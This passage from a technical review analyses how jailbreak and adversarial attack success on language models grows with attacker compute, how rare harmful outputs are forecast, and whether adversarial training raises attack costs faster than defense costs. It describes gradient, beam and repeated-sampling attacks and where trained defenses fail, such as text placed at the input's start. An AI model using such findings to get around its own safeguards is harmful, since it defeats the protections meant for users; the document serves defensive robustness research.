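The exponent ν describes how rare the targets near the minimum are. If p_min is zero, μ is also zero and only the power law remains. If p_min is 0.001, the exponential factor dominates after roughly 1,000 attempts.

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, success grew slowly, at a polynomial rate, when they repeatedly sampled answers to plain requests. Adding adversarial text to the request made the growth exponential for Llama-3.2-3B, but growth for GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law. They attribute the difference to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that Halder and colleagues' trends were qualitatively consistent for models from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

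In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this explanation of the exponential part. In an attack with 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli argues that the later switch to exponential growth is consistent with a side effect of using a finite list of requests. Any such list has a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, only that request's exponential curve is left. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the switch came later for larger subsets, as the finite-list explanation predicts.

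Biroli proposes that −log p is approximately normally distributed, so p is approximately log-normal. Very small values of p are then rarer than under any power law, and the exponent keeps rising slowly with the number of attempts. After fitting this distribution to 100 variations per request, Biroli predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

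If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is log-normal across requests, the mean number of attempts needed is finite. It equals e^(m + s²/2), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of −log p. Biroli estimates m = 4.40 and s = 1.76 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the median request takes about 81 attempts and the mean is about 380. The median is still the better summary, because under this distribution the hardest 5% of requests account for more than half of the mean.

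Biroli's evidence against a constant exponent is strong for the models tested, which were all open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an attacker with only a chat window can't do. It is less clear whether the result applies to the larger commercial models that Hughes and colleagues attacked, although their curve for GPT-4o did bend slightly below the power law, as it would if the exponent were rising. Neither study can show whether the mean is finite, because a list of 159 or 400 requests contains almost no information about targets as rare as one in 10,000.

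Researchers have also fitted other curves. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses a saturating exponential, in which success rises with computation toward a ceiling. A ceiling below 100% would mean that an attack can't break some targets, however long it runs. Work on adversarial training instead fits the log-odds of success to the logarithm of the attacker's computation.

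### Forecasting rare failures

A developer about to release a model may care more about the most dangerous requests than about the most resistant ones. Users will send far more queries than any test contains, and a single bad answer may cause harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that never produces the behavior in testing can still have a probability of one in 100,000, and 100,000 such queries, each sampled once, would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. The risk is usually concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities, so forecasting it means predicting the largest probability among, say, 90,000 queries from a sample of 900.

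Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it. For a deployment of 90,000 queries, the extended line gives the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed.

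The forecasting method was tested on automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true maximum in 86% of cases. That margin is wide if the forecast is 1% and the truth is 10%, but the sample was a hundred times smaller than the deployment. Across all the sample sizes tested, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. More frequent underestimates are worse for safety because they make a model look less risky than it is.

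The straight line is based on only ten queries, so another sample could give a noticeably different forecast. More accurate estimates of individual probabilities could help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its method to produce them. A harder problem is that Jones and colleagues assume queries after release resemble those in the test and attackers don't adapt. If somebody invents a new kind of jailbreak, the old sample contains no information about it.

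### When attempts are not independent

All these curves depend on what counts as a separate attempt. Suppose half of the possible wordings of a request have a 2% chance of working and the other half have no chance. An attacker who chooses wordings at random has a 63% chance of success after trying 100 different wordings once each, but only a 43% chance after trying one wording 100 times, even though the average chance per attempt is 1% in both cases. Biroli's model therefore counts wordings and answers per wording separately, and predicts diminishing returns from sampling the same wording too often.

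Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the jailbreak attempts behind the power laws were not fully independent, because Hughes and colleagues drew them in batches of 60 and stopped working on a request once it succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this explains why their two ways of estimating b agreed less well on jailbreaks, but they say that it does not affect their theorems.

Errors by the judge are more serious because they accumulate with each attempt. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to have given one on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts each. Biroli had two automated judges score the same answers. The first marked 4.4% as harmful and the second 0.3%. People who checked samples without seeing the verdicts agreed with only 14% of the first judge's "harmful" verdicts and 79% of the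 second's. The figures of 81 and 380 attempts come from the first judge, so the effort needed to get a truly harmful answer is probably much higher.

Hughes and colleagues had people review the apparent successes, which avoids many false positives but distorts the results in another way. The attack stopped trying a request after an apparent success, so if reviewers later rejected that success, the request counted as a failure even though the attack had attempts left. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the curve level off as if the attack had reached a limit.

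In practice, an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise p over time, and a provider that notices the attempts can end them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has only a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. Continuing after that requires opening new accounts, which adds to the attacker's effort.

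## What would it mean for scaling to favor the defender?

The curves so far describe an attacker who spends more against a defense that stays the same. Developers spend more too, so it also matters how quickly defense spending raises the attacker's costs. Let D be the amount the defender has spent and A(D) the attack cost needed to reach some fixed success rate. The offense–defense slope is the percentage rise in A for each one percent rise in D:

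s = d log A / d log D.

On a chart with logarithmic axes, s is the slope of the curve of attacker effort A against defense D. If s is constant, A(D) = c·D^s, with c constant, so multiplying the defense by k multiplies attacker effort by k^s. With s = 0.5, for example, doubling the defense raises attacker effort 1.41 times, and raising attacker effort tenfold takes a hundredfold increase in defense.

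| Slope s | Attack cost after doubling the defense | Defense increase for a tenfold attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19× | 10,000× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 100× |
| 1 | 2× | 10× |
| 2 | 4× | 3.2× |

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) treat a slope of 1 as the dividing line. If both sides double their compute, the attack success rate stays the same at a slope of 1 and rises at a lower slope. All the slopes they measured were below 1.

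The dividing line moves if the two budgets grow at different rates. Suppose the defender's budget is multiplied by g each year and the attacker's by h. The attack cost then grows by a factor of g^s a year, where s is the slope, and the defender keeps up only if g^s is at least h. If s = 0.5 and both budgets double every year, the attacker can afford 32 times as many attacks after ten years. To prevent that, the defender would have to quadruple spending every year, reaching about a million times the original budget while the attacker's grew about a thousandfold. Cheaper computing also favors the attacker whenever s is below 1, because it lets both sides buy more computation in the same proportion.

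### Encryption as a yardstick

Encryption favors the defender far more. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computation than encrypting with a 40-bit key. Yet the longer key has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values.

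They also calculated how many bits to add to a key to keep it safe for twenty years. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, attackers will by then be able to try about 10,000 times as many keys for the same money. Adding 14 bits is enough to offset that, whereas a defender with a slope of 0.5 would have to spend 100 million times as much.

An exponential relationship has no fixed slope on a log-log plot. If we pessimistically assume that the compute needed for encryption grows in proportion to key length, the slope for an n-bit key is about 0.69n, which is 28 for a 40-bit key and 89 for a 128-bit key. The defender's return on compute therefore improves with every bit, whereas under a power law with s = 0.5, each tenfold increase in attacker effort takes a hundredfold increase in the defender's compute.

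These figures apply only to attackers who must try keys one by one. Blaze and colleagues assumed that no shortcut exists, but warned that cryptographers consider this a "rash assumption" and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long. Adversarial training has no equivalent of the extra key bit, because nothing guarantees that another round will double the attacker's work.

### Slope, shift and share

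The slope describes a single model. Someone who asks whether scaling favors the defender may instead want to know what happens as models get larger, and there are two common ways to measure that.

Howe and colleagues argue that the shift of the whole curve as models grow matters more in the long run than the slope for any one model. Even if every model has a slope below 1, larger models might need less defense compute to force an attacker to use the same amount of compute. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

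But part of such a shift can be an effect of counting in FLOPs. Suppose a model k times as large costs k times as much per step to train and to attack, but is no harder to fool. Its curve is then

A = k·c·(D/k)^s = k^(1−s)·c·D^s.

With s = 0.5 and k = 100, the attack takes ten times as much compute at every level of defense compute, even though it needs the same number of steps after the same number of training rounds. Dividing both amounts by the model's pretraining compute removes this effect if all the models were pretrained on the same amount of text. Howe and colleagues divide attack compute this way when they compare models of different sizes.

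The other measure is the share of the pretraining budget that defense takes up. Canale models the cost of holding the success rate at a fixed target as

B = a·N^α,

where N is the model's size. If the pretraining budget grows as N^β, defense takes a shrinking share of it whenever α is less than β. With α = 0.6, about what Canale found for one set of classifiers, and β = 1, a model ten times as large costs four times as much to defend, but the share falls by 60%. If developers also increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, β is 2. Even a defense cost that grew as N^1.5 would then take a shrinking share.

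A shrinking share means that a given level of protection is becoming easier for developers to provide. The share can shrink even while every model's slope stays well below 1, because it measures the resources needed to resist an attack of fixed strength and doesn't account for any growth in attackers' budgets.

### Paying once or paying per target

A slope below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the defender loses. The slope compares rates of growth, but an attacker also cares about the total effort an attack takes. A developer also trains a model only once, while an attacker may have to spend that effort again for every target.

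Suppose a developer has spent $1 million on adversarial training, and attackers must spend $50 to succeed against one target. If the slope is 0.5, quadrupling the developer's total spending to $4 million would double the attackers' cost to $100 per target. For attackers with 200,000 targets, the total cost would rise from $10 million to $20 million, so the developer would have added $10 million to their costs by spending another $3 million. If each success earns the attacker $80, the attacks would no longer be profitable.

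The result is very different if an attacker can find a universal jailbreak for $5,000 and reuse it for almost nothing. The same $3 million would raise the price of the jailbreak to $10,000, adding only $5,000 to the cost of attacking all 200,000 targets. Timm and colleagues' estimates of $58 and $278 for universal jailbreaks suggest that attackers can sometimes find and reuse jailbreaks this cheaply.

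Attacks on encryption can also have a high upfront cost and a low cost per key. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a company could spend $300,000 on custom chips and recover a 56-bit key every three hours. If the machine ran continuously for three years, each key would cost $38, but someone who wanted only one key would still have to spend the full $300,000.

Defense can also have recurring costs. A developer has to train each new model to resist attacks, and a filter that checks every message adds to the cost of serving ordinary users. A full comparison therefore needs to include the one-time and recurring costs on both sides, along with the number of targets and users.

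Some attackers will give up if the expected return is too low. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyze a game in which the defender chooses its spending first and the attacker responds. Both then race to find a flaw. If the attacker finds it first, they gain v per unit of time until the defender repairs it. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all once

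m·μ ≥ v·r/c.

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs them after a break-in, r is the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that unit. Faster repair helps the defender because it leaves the attacker less time to profit.

The defender may still decide that deterrence costs too much. With the repair rate fixed, and existing defenses too weak to deter the attacker, full deterrence is worth buying only if raising m by one unit costs no more than

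L·c/(2·v·r),

where L is the defender's loss per unit of time. The attacker pays c/r for the same increase in discovery rate. If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, full deterrence is therefore worthwhile only if the defender can find flaws at half the attacker's price or less. If the defender stands to lose 100 times what the attacker gains, it can pay up to 50 times the attacker's price. The calculation assumes that attackers know how good the defenses are and are in it for the gain.

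### Investment that first helps the attacker

So far the slope has been constant, but it can change as both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explores this for wars and cyberattacks. Earlier writers on international security had often described the balance between offense and defense as a fixed ratio. For example, an attacker might need $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, and therefore $6 million to overcome $2 million. This in effect assumes a slope of 1.

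Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a function F(A, D) that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. They then measure how easy an attack is by

R(D) = D / (the smallest A that achieves the chosen level of success).

The denominator of R is the A(D) defined above, so R is proportional to D^(1−s) when the slope s is constant. R rises with D if s is below 1, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive scaling, and falls if s is above 1, which they call defensive scaling.

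Their model of software attacks shows how one can turn into the other. A program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one on average. The attacker and the defender search independently, and the attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found. The expected number of usable flaws, known as zero-days, is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

With ten flaws, an attacker needs 10/(10 − D) units of effort to find one zero-day on average, if D is at most 9. On log-log axes, the slope of that effort against D is D/(10 − D).

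| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort for one zero-day | Slope | Zero-days if both make the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.33 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 9.00 | 0.9 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. The slope can therefore be below 1 at low spending and well above 1 at higher spending.

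Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. In their example, the front has ten points, each side can place at most one unit of troops at each point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates them. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units of the attacker's troops get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point and no attacking troops get through.

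Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. France had not extended the line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

This pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. Fully covering a point must stop nearly all attacks there, and the defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. Lower spending must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if and only if it succeeds at one or more points.

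Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a wall around the target. If an interceptor hits its missile 80% of the time and the defender fires one at each, then on average two of ten missiles get through, or 20 of 100, so the damage grows as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for this case gives a slope of x/(1 + x), where x = (D/A)·log(1/(1 − P)) and P is the chance that an interceptor hits. The slope is always below 1, and is 0.62 in the example. They thought defense against swarms of drones might eventually reach saturation, but were far from certain.

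*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that some uses of AI may favor offense, as missiles do. For example, a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker model.

### Does a language model run out of weaknesses?

The software model comes to favor the defender because the flaws run out. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a different model, in which they may not run out. The rate of discovery falls with search time t as t^(−α). The total number of discoveries approaches a limit if α is above 1, but keeps growing as t^(1−α) if α is below 1. Lohn and Jackson estimated α from earlier experiments as 2 to 4 for simple programs that feed software mutated inputs, and about 0.4 for people who search for flaws for rewards. At 0.4, searching ten times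 as long finds about four times as many flaws. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that the supply can't be infinite, but the human searchers showed no sign of exhausting it. Better search tools might then mainly give defenders more flaws to manage and attackers more to exploit.

The number of possible inputs to a language model is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A developer could cover a useful part of that space only if each repair worked against many related attacks.

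Majumdar and Chavan calculate how much it helps when one repair fixes a whole family of attacks. Suppose a tester tries one of N attacks at random in each round, and the developer repairs any weakness it exposes. Covering all N attacks takes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds on average, or about 7,500 rounds for 1,000 attacks. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. Both figures assume that repairs work and that later training doesn't undo them. If longer inputs or new tools keep adding attacks, some attack may still work at any given time, even if the developer eventually repairs the weakness behind each one.

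Attacks on language models also differ from software flaws, which stop being useful once everyone has installed the repair. Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so training may make an attack less likely to work without reducing its chance to zero. Majumdar and Chavan count an attack on such a system as covered when its chance of causing harm is below a chosen threshold. But even a small chance adds up over many attempts. If the provider doesn't limit attempts, full coverage of a point no longer stops nearly all attacks there, and the model resembles the missile case more than the software case.

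Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept Garfinkel and Dafoe's result but point out that it helps defenders only if they invest, and many organizations don't. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They also note that systems keep changing and that fixes can introduce new flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI searches for software flaws will eventually favor defenders, but only after a difficult 2026 and 2027, because organizations are slow to install fixes. Slow installation is a serious problem for a model with published weights, since people can keep using the old copy, but less of a problem for a model that runs on its developer's servers, where one update protects every user.

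Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single balance is worth defining. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and thinks it is more useful to ask how AI changes each one. The offense–defense slope avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to a specific attack, defense and success rate, but for the same reason it may not carry over to another attack.

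Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that the error is likely to favor the defender. They found that the defender does better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. A developer creates this situation by training a model against one attack algorithm and then testing it with the same one. When Howe and colleagues tested their models against attacks not used in training, the slopes were worse for the defender.

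## Does adversarial training raise attack costs faster than it costs the defender?

In experiments by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training increased the compute an attacker needed by a smaller percentage than the compute the defender used, at every model size. They trained models on attacks, recorded the compute this took, and measured how much more compute an attacker then needed. The team, most of them at FAR.AI, posted its first results in July 2024 and presented an expanded study at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

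The study tests language models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text, so they differ in little except size. Qwen2.5 is a newer and far more capable family, trained on up to 18 trillion tokens.

### Why the models labeled text instead of writing it

Most of the tests did not involve jailbreaks. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that picks the next token with one that picks between two labels, then trained it on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks:

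- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless (two tasks): in which of two conversations does an AI assistant behave better in that respect?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

An attack adds text that doesn't affect the right answer. It succeeds if the model labeled the original input correctly but mislabels the altered one.

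This makes success unambiguous because a program can check the label, so the results contain none of the judge errors that build up over many attempts in jailbreak tests. Classifiers also let the team compare very small models with large ones, because even the smallest Pythia model labeled 98% of emails and 86% of reviews correctly. For comparison, the team included one generative task, in which Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests and GPT-4o judged the responses. Before any attack, the largest model refused 98% of these requests but the smallest refused only 56%, and attack effort can't be measured on requests a model already complies with.

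Helpful and Harmless are less informative for the smallest models. The smallest Pythia model was correct about 60% of the time on both, where guessing would give 50%. Many of its correct labels must have been lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance could change.

Developers use classifiers to filter the inputs and outputs of AI systems, as Redwood did with its injury filter, so the robustness of classifiers matters in its own right.

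The study used three attacks. The random attack adds ten random tokens and keeps drawing new ones until the label changes or the budget runs out. The gradient attack, the type that Ehghaghi and colleagues also used, uses the model's weights to improve ten added tokens step by step. The beam attack builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the most promising candidates, and needs no gradients.

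### The training loop and its cost

In each round of adversarial training, the team first altered 200 randomly chosen training examples to attack the current model and added them to a growing pool. The model then trained on 1,000 correctly labeled examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. The number of attacked examples rose by 200 per round, from 200 in the first round to 800 in the fourth, and stayed at 800 after that. Once the pool held more than 800, the sampling favored attacks that were recent or that fooled the model badly. At the end of each round, the team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, for testing.

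An attack of fixed strength would soon have stopped finding anything to train on. Howe and colleagues therefore raised the number of gradient-attack steps in a straight line over the course of training. In round r of R, it was

k = 8 + 56·r/R,

which reaches 64 at the end. The largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds, the 1-billion-parameter model for 8 and the smallest for 60.

The team varied the number of rounds to use similar amounts of compute at each model size, but limits of 5 and 60 rounds prevented this for the largest and smallest models. Multiplying parameters by rounds suggests that the largest model's 5 rounds took more than 100 times as much compute as the smallest model's 60.

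The defender's cost is the sum

D = training + search for attacks,

and the search accounts for nearly all of it. At each step, the gradient attack tests 128 altered versions of an input. With 200 inputs, that is about 200,000 versions in a round of 8 steps and 1.6 million in a round of 64, while the training itself uses only 1,000 examples. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, ran a similar procedure and found that training took less than 3% of the total FLOPs. A late round also costs about eight times as much as an early one, although it adds the same 200 examples to the pool.

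Howe and colleagues divided the compute for attacking a whole test set by the number of examples in it, because they wanted to know how much compute an attacker needs to have a chance of breaking the model once. The attacker's figure therefore covers an attack on one email, while the defender's covers a whole training run, which the developer does only once.

### Size alone does not reliably help

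Before any adversarial training, larger models were sometimes more robust. On IMDB film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on WordLength, model size made no difference. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and its effect on Helpful was unclear.

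Chance explains some of this. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the first results, describes tests on checkpoints from the last 3% of Pythia's original training. The checkpoints were nearly identical, but their robustness varied widely. The choice of checkpoint and random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

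In the generative task, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the generative versions had undergone and the classifiers had not. The pattern may not hold across developers, because their safety training differs. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven generative models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and reports that size does not predict robustness. It also reports that the models' ranking depends on how attack success is measured, a problem that does not arise with classifiers.

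### How success grows with attack compute

The results were much more regular when Howe and colleagues held the model fixed and gave the attack more compute. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the compute spent on one input. The odds of success are ρ/(1 − ρ), so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. On a chart of the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of compute, the results lay roughly along a straight line:

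log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀κ + b.

Solving for the success rate gives

ρ = 10^b·κ^a / (1 + 10^b·κ^a).

When success is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so

ρ ≈ 10^b·κ^a.

When failure is rare,

1 − ρ ≈ 10^(−b)·κ^(−a).

The success rate therefore grows as a power of compute when it is low, and when it is high, the failure rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the same power. If a = 1, doubling the compute raises a 2% success rate to 3.9%, a 50% rate to 67%, and a 98% rate to 99%.

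The second limit has the same form as the power law that Hughes and colleagues found for repeated jailbreak attempts. The logit law also exactly fits the earlier example of targets for which the chance that an attempt succeeds is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average success rate after k attempts in that example was k/(k + 1), which makes the odds equal to k, so a = 1 and b = 0. However, a gradient attack isn't a series of independent attempts, and the straight line is an empirical fit that Howe and colleagues warn is misleading in some cases.

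In general, *a* was smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. But for the gradient attack on Pythia, model size hardly affected *a* on PasswordMatch or WordLength, and for the beam attack on Spam, larger models had a higher *a*.

These comparisons divide attack compute by the compute used in the model's original training, which for Pythia is equivalent to counting attack steps. Larger Pythia models took more steps to break, so they were harder to fool as well as needing more compute to run. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps, and attacking the larger ones took more compute mainly because each step used more.

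### Robustness after a few rounds

Within five rounds, adversarial training reduced the gradient attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. More rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more FLOPs. A developer who pays human red-teamers to write each example would spend less on wages with a larger model, even if each round of training takes more compute.

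The schedule may exaggerate this advantage. By its fifth round, the largest model was training on attacks of 64 steps, while the smallest was training on attacks of about 13. Canale, who later reanalyzed the data, points out that this slower increase in attack steps probably raised the compute needed to train the small models. The schedule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because larger models also learned faster in the 2024 experiments, which trained on attacks of a fixed ten steps.

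A large model that was more robust than a small one before adversarial training kept its lead but did not extend it. In the 2024 account, larger models leveled off at a higher level of robustness, but the small models had received much less compute.

In one example, before adversarial training, an attack on the Pythia spam classifiers that used a millionth of the original training compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. By these figures, attacking one email took a tenth as much compute as the whole defense, so attacking 100 emails would take ten times as much compute as the defense.

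### Every slope was below 1

To measure the slope, Howe and colleagues found how many steps the gradient attack needed to reach a 2% success rate at each checkpoint, interpolating between steps. They converted this into FLOPs per input and plotted it on logarithmic axes against the adversarial-training compute spent up to that checkpoint. On the Spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia, meaning that doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attack needed. They plotted other tasks and Qwen2.5 the same way, and concluded that attackers outpaced defenders for all the models studied.

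The paper plots the slopes on charts but doesn't give their values. It supports the conclusion that they are below 1, but how far below matters a lot to a developer. Making attacks take ten times as much effort requires about 13 times as much defense compute at a slope of 0.9, and more than 2,000 times as much at a slope of 0.3.

The charts plot the effort needed for a 2% success rate. Someone who attacks many inputs at that level succeeds on one in 50, so each success takes about 50 times the plotted effort. An attacker who needs a particular input to work must put more effort into that input. Under the logit law, raising the success rate from 2% to 50% takes 49 times as much compute if a = 1, 7 times as much if a = 2, and 2,401 times as much if a = 0.5.

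The logit law also shows when the slope would be the same for any target. Suppose adversarial training lowers the attacker's log-odds by c for every tenfold increase in D and leaves a unchanged. Then

log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀κ − c·log₁₀D + constant.

Holding the success rate fixed gives a slope of

s = c/a,

whatever the rate is. The defender gains on the attacker only if c is greater than a, meaning that a tenfold increase in defense lowers the odds by more than a tenfold increase in attack raises them. If training also makes a smaller, the slope is higher at higher success rates. A slope measured at 2% would then understate how much protection the training gives against an attacker who needs to succeed most of the time.

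A slope below 1 need not mean that the defender's returns are diminishing. An untrained model already takes some effort, A₀, to break. If every FLOP of training added the same amount, m, to the attack cost, the cost would be

A = A₀ + mD,

and the slope would be mD/(A₀ + mD). That is 0.5 when training has doubled the attack cost and 0.9 when it has raised it tenfold. It approaches 1 but never reaches it. Some of the shortfall that Howe and colleagues found could come from this starting cost, especially in early rounds and for models that were fairly robust to begin with. The attacker still keeps up by matching the defender's percentage increases, but a slope somewhat below 1 is compatible with training that works just as well in the tenth round as in the first.

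The measurements have limited range and precision. The team tested each checkpoint on 500 attacked examples, so a 2% success rate means about ten successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 3.6%. The evaluations also ran for at most 128 steps, and the chart omits checkpoints that held the attack below 2% throughout. Adversarial training helped these checkpoints most, so omitting them probably makes the slope look lower than it is, though by how much is unknown.

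The slope also describes only one training recipe. Howe and colleagues chose a schedule that would work across very different model sizes and did not search for the one that gives the most robustness per FLOP. A better schedule would give more robustness for the same compute, and might also make the slope steeper.

Attacks that differ from those used in training shift the curve in the attacker's favor. Models of every size trained on the gradient attack still resisted the weaker beam attack, and they kept improving with more training. When the attack placed its added text 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while the curves of smaller models rose more slowly or leveled off. When the added text came at the beginning, no model gained reliably from more training, so the attacker needed little or no extra effort. The team ran that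 test with only one random seed because it was expensive. Training on the weak random attack gave only a little protection against the gradient attack. It lowered the gradient attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped large models less. The 2024 account had instead reported gains only for larger models, but it used a different training schedule and a much shorter test attack. In Canale's reanalysis, no amount of training on the random attack brought the gradient attack's success rate down to 10%.

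### Cheaper adversarial training

The search for attacks takes nearly all of the defender's compute, so the obvious way to improve the balance is to make that search more efficient. Howe and colleagues suggested that one such method, latent adversarial training, might even change the slopes enough to favor the defender. It adds small disturbances directly to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, rather than searching for attacking text, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It uses gradients to find the most damaging disturbances, so a few passes through the model replace thousands of trial inputs.

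He, Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three of the tasks Howe and colleagues used. The table shows their results for film reviews. Compute is in TFLOPs per 512-token training example, and the success rates are for a ten-step gradient attack on 100 examples.

| Model | Success, no defense | Text search: compute | Text search: success | Latent training: compute | Latent training: success |
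|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 162 | 19% | 29 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 331 | 35% | 66 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3,750 | 58% | 167 | 2% |

Latent training took about a fifth as much compute as text search on the two smaller models. On Llama it took less than a twentieth, but that comparison is less reliable. Llama has 2.4 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, and its latent training took 2.5 times as much compute, as expected from its size. But its text search took 11 times as much, which size alone can't explain. Llama was also trained with different settings, which may account for part of the difference.

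Latent training's advantage did not carry over to the other tasks. On Pythia-1.4B, the attack succeeded on 29% of emails after latent training and 11% after training with text search. On PasswordMatch, the rates were 88% and 4%, compared with 92% for an undefended model, so latent training barely helped. He, Lin and colleagues think this is because PasswordMatch inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long. Ten added tokens change such an input far more than they change a film review, and small internal disturbances don't imitate that large a change well. Text search takes more compute, but it trains the model on the same kind of attack it will face.

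A further variant of latent training searches for disturbances on a trimmed copy of the model and adjusts only a tiny share of its parameters, which saved another 30% of the compute on average. On film reviews, this variant raised the attack success rate by 13 to 19 percentage points, but on emails the rate was 8%, lower than with either of the other methods.

Even a large saving need not change the slope. If a defender can buy the same training for a fraction 1/q of the compute, the attack cost becomes

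A = c·(qD)^s = q^s·c·D^s.

With s = 0.5, a fivefold saving in defense compute makes attacks take 2.2 times as much compute, however much the defender uses. This gain happens only once, and to change the slope, a new method's advantage would have to keep growing as defense compute rises. He, Lin and colleagues tested latent training with a fixed ten-step attack, which measures a success rate rather than the compute needed to reach a target, so their results can't show whether its advantage grows.

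### Generative models

Adversarial training might be less effective for a chatbot than for a classifier, which has only two possible answers. A chatbot can receive harmful requests in many wordings and help with them in many ways, so each adversarial example covers a smaller part of what an attacker could try.

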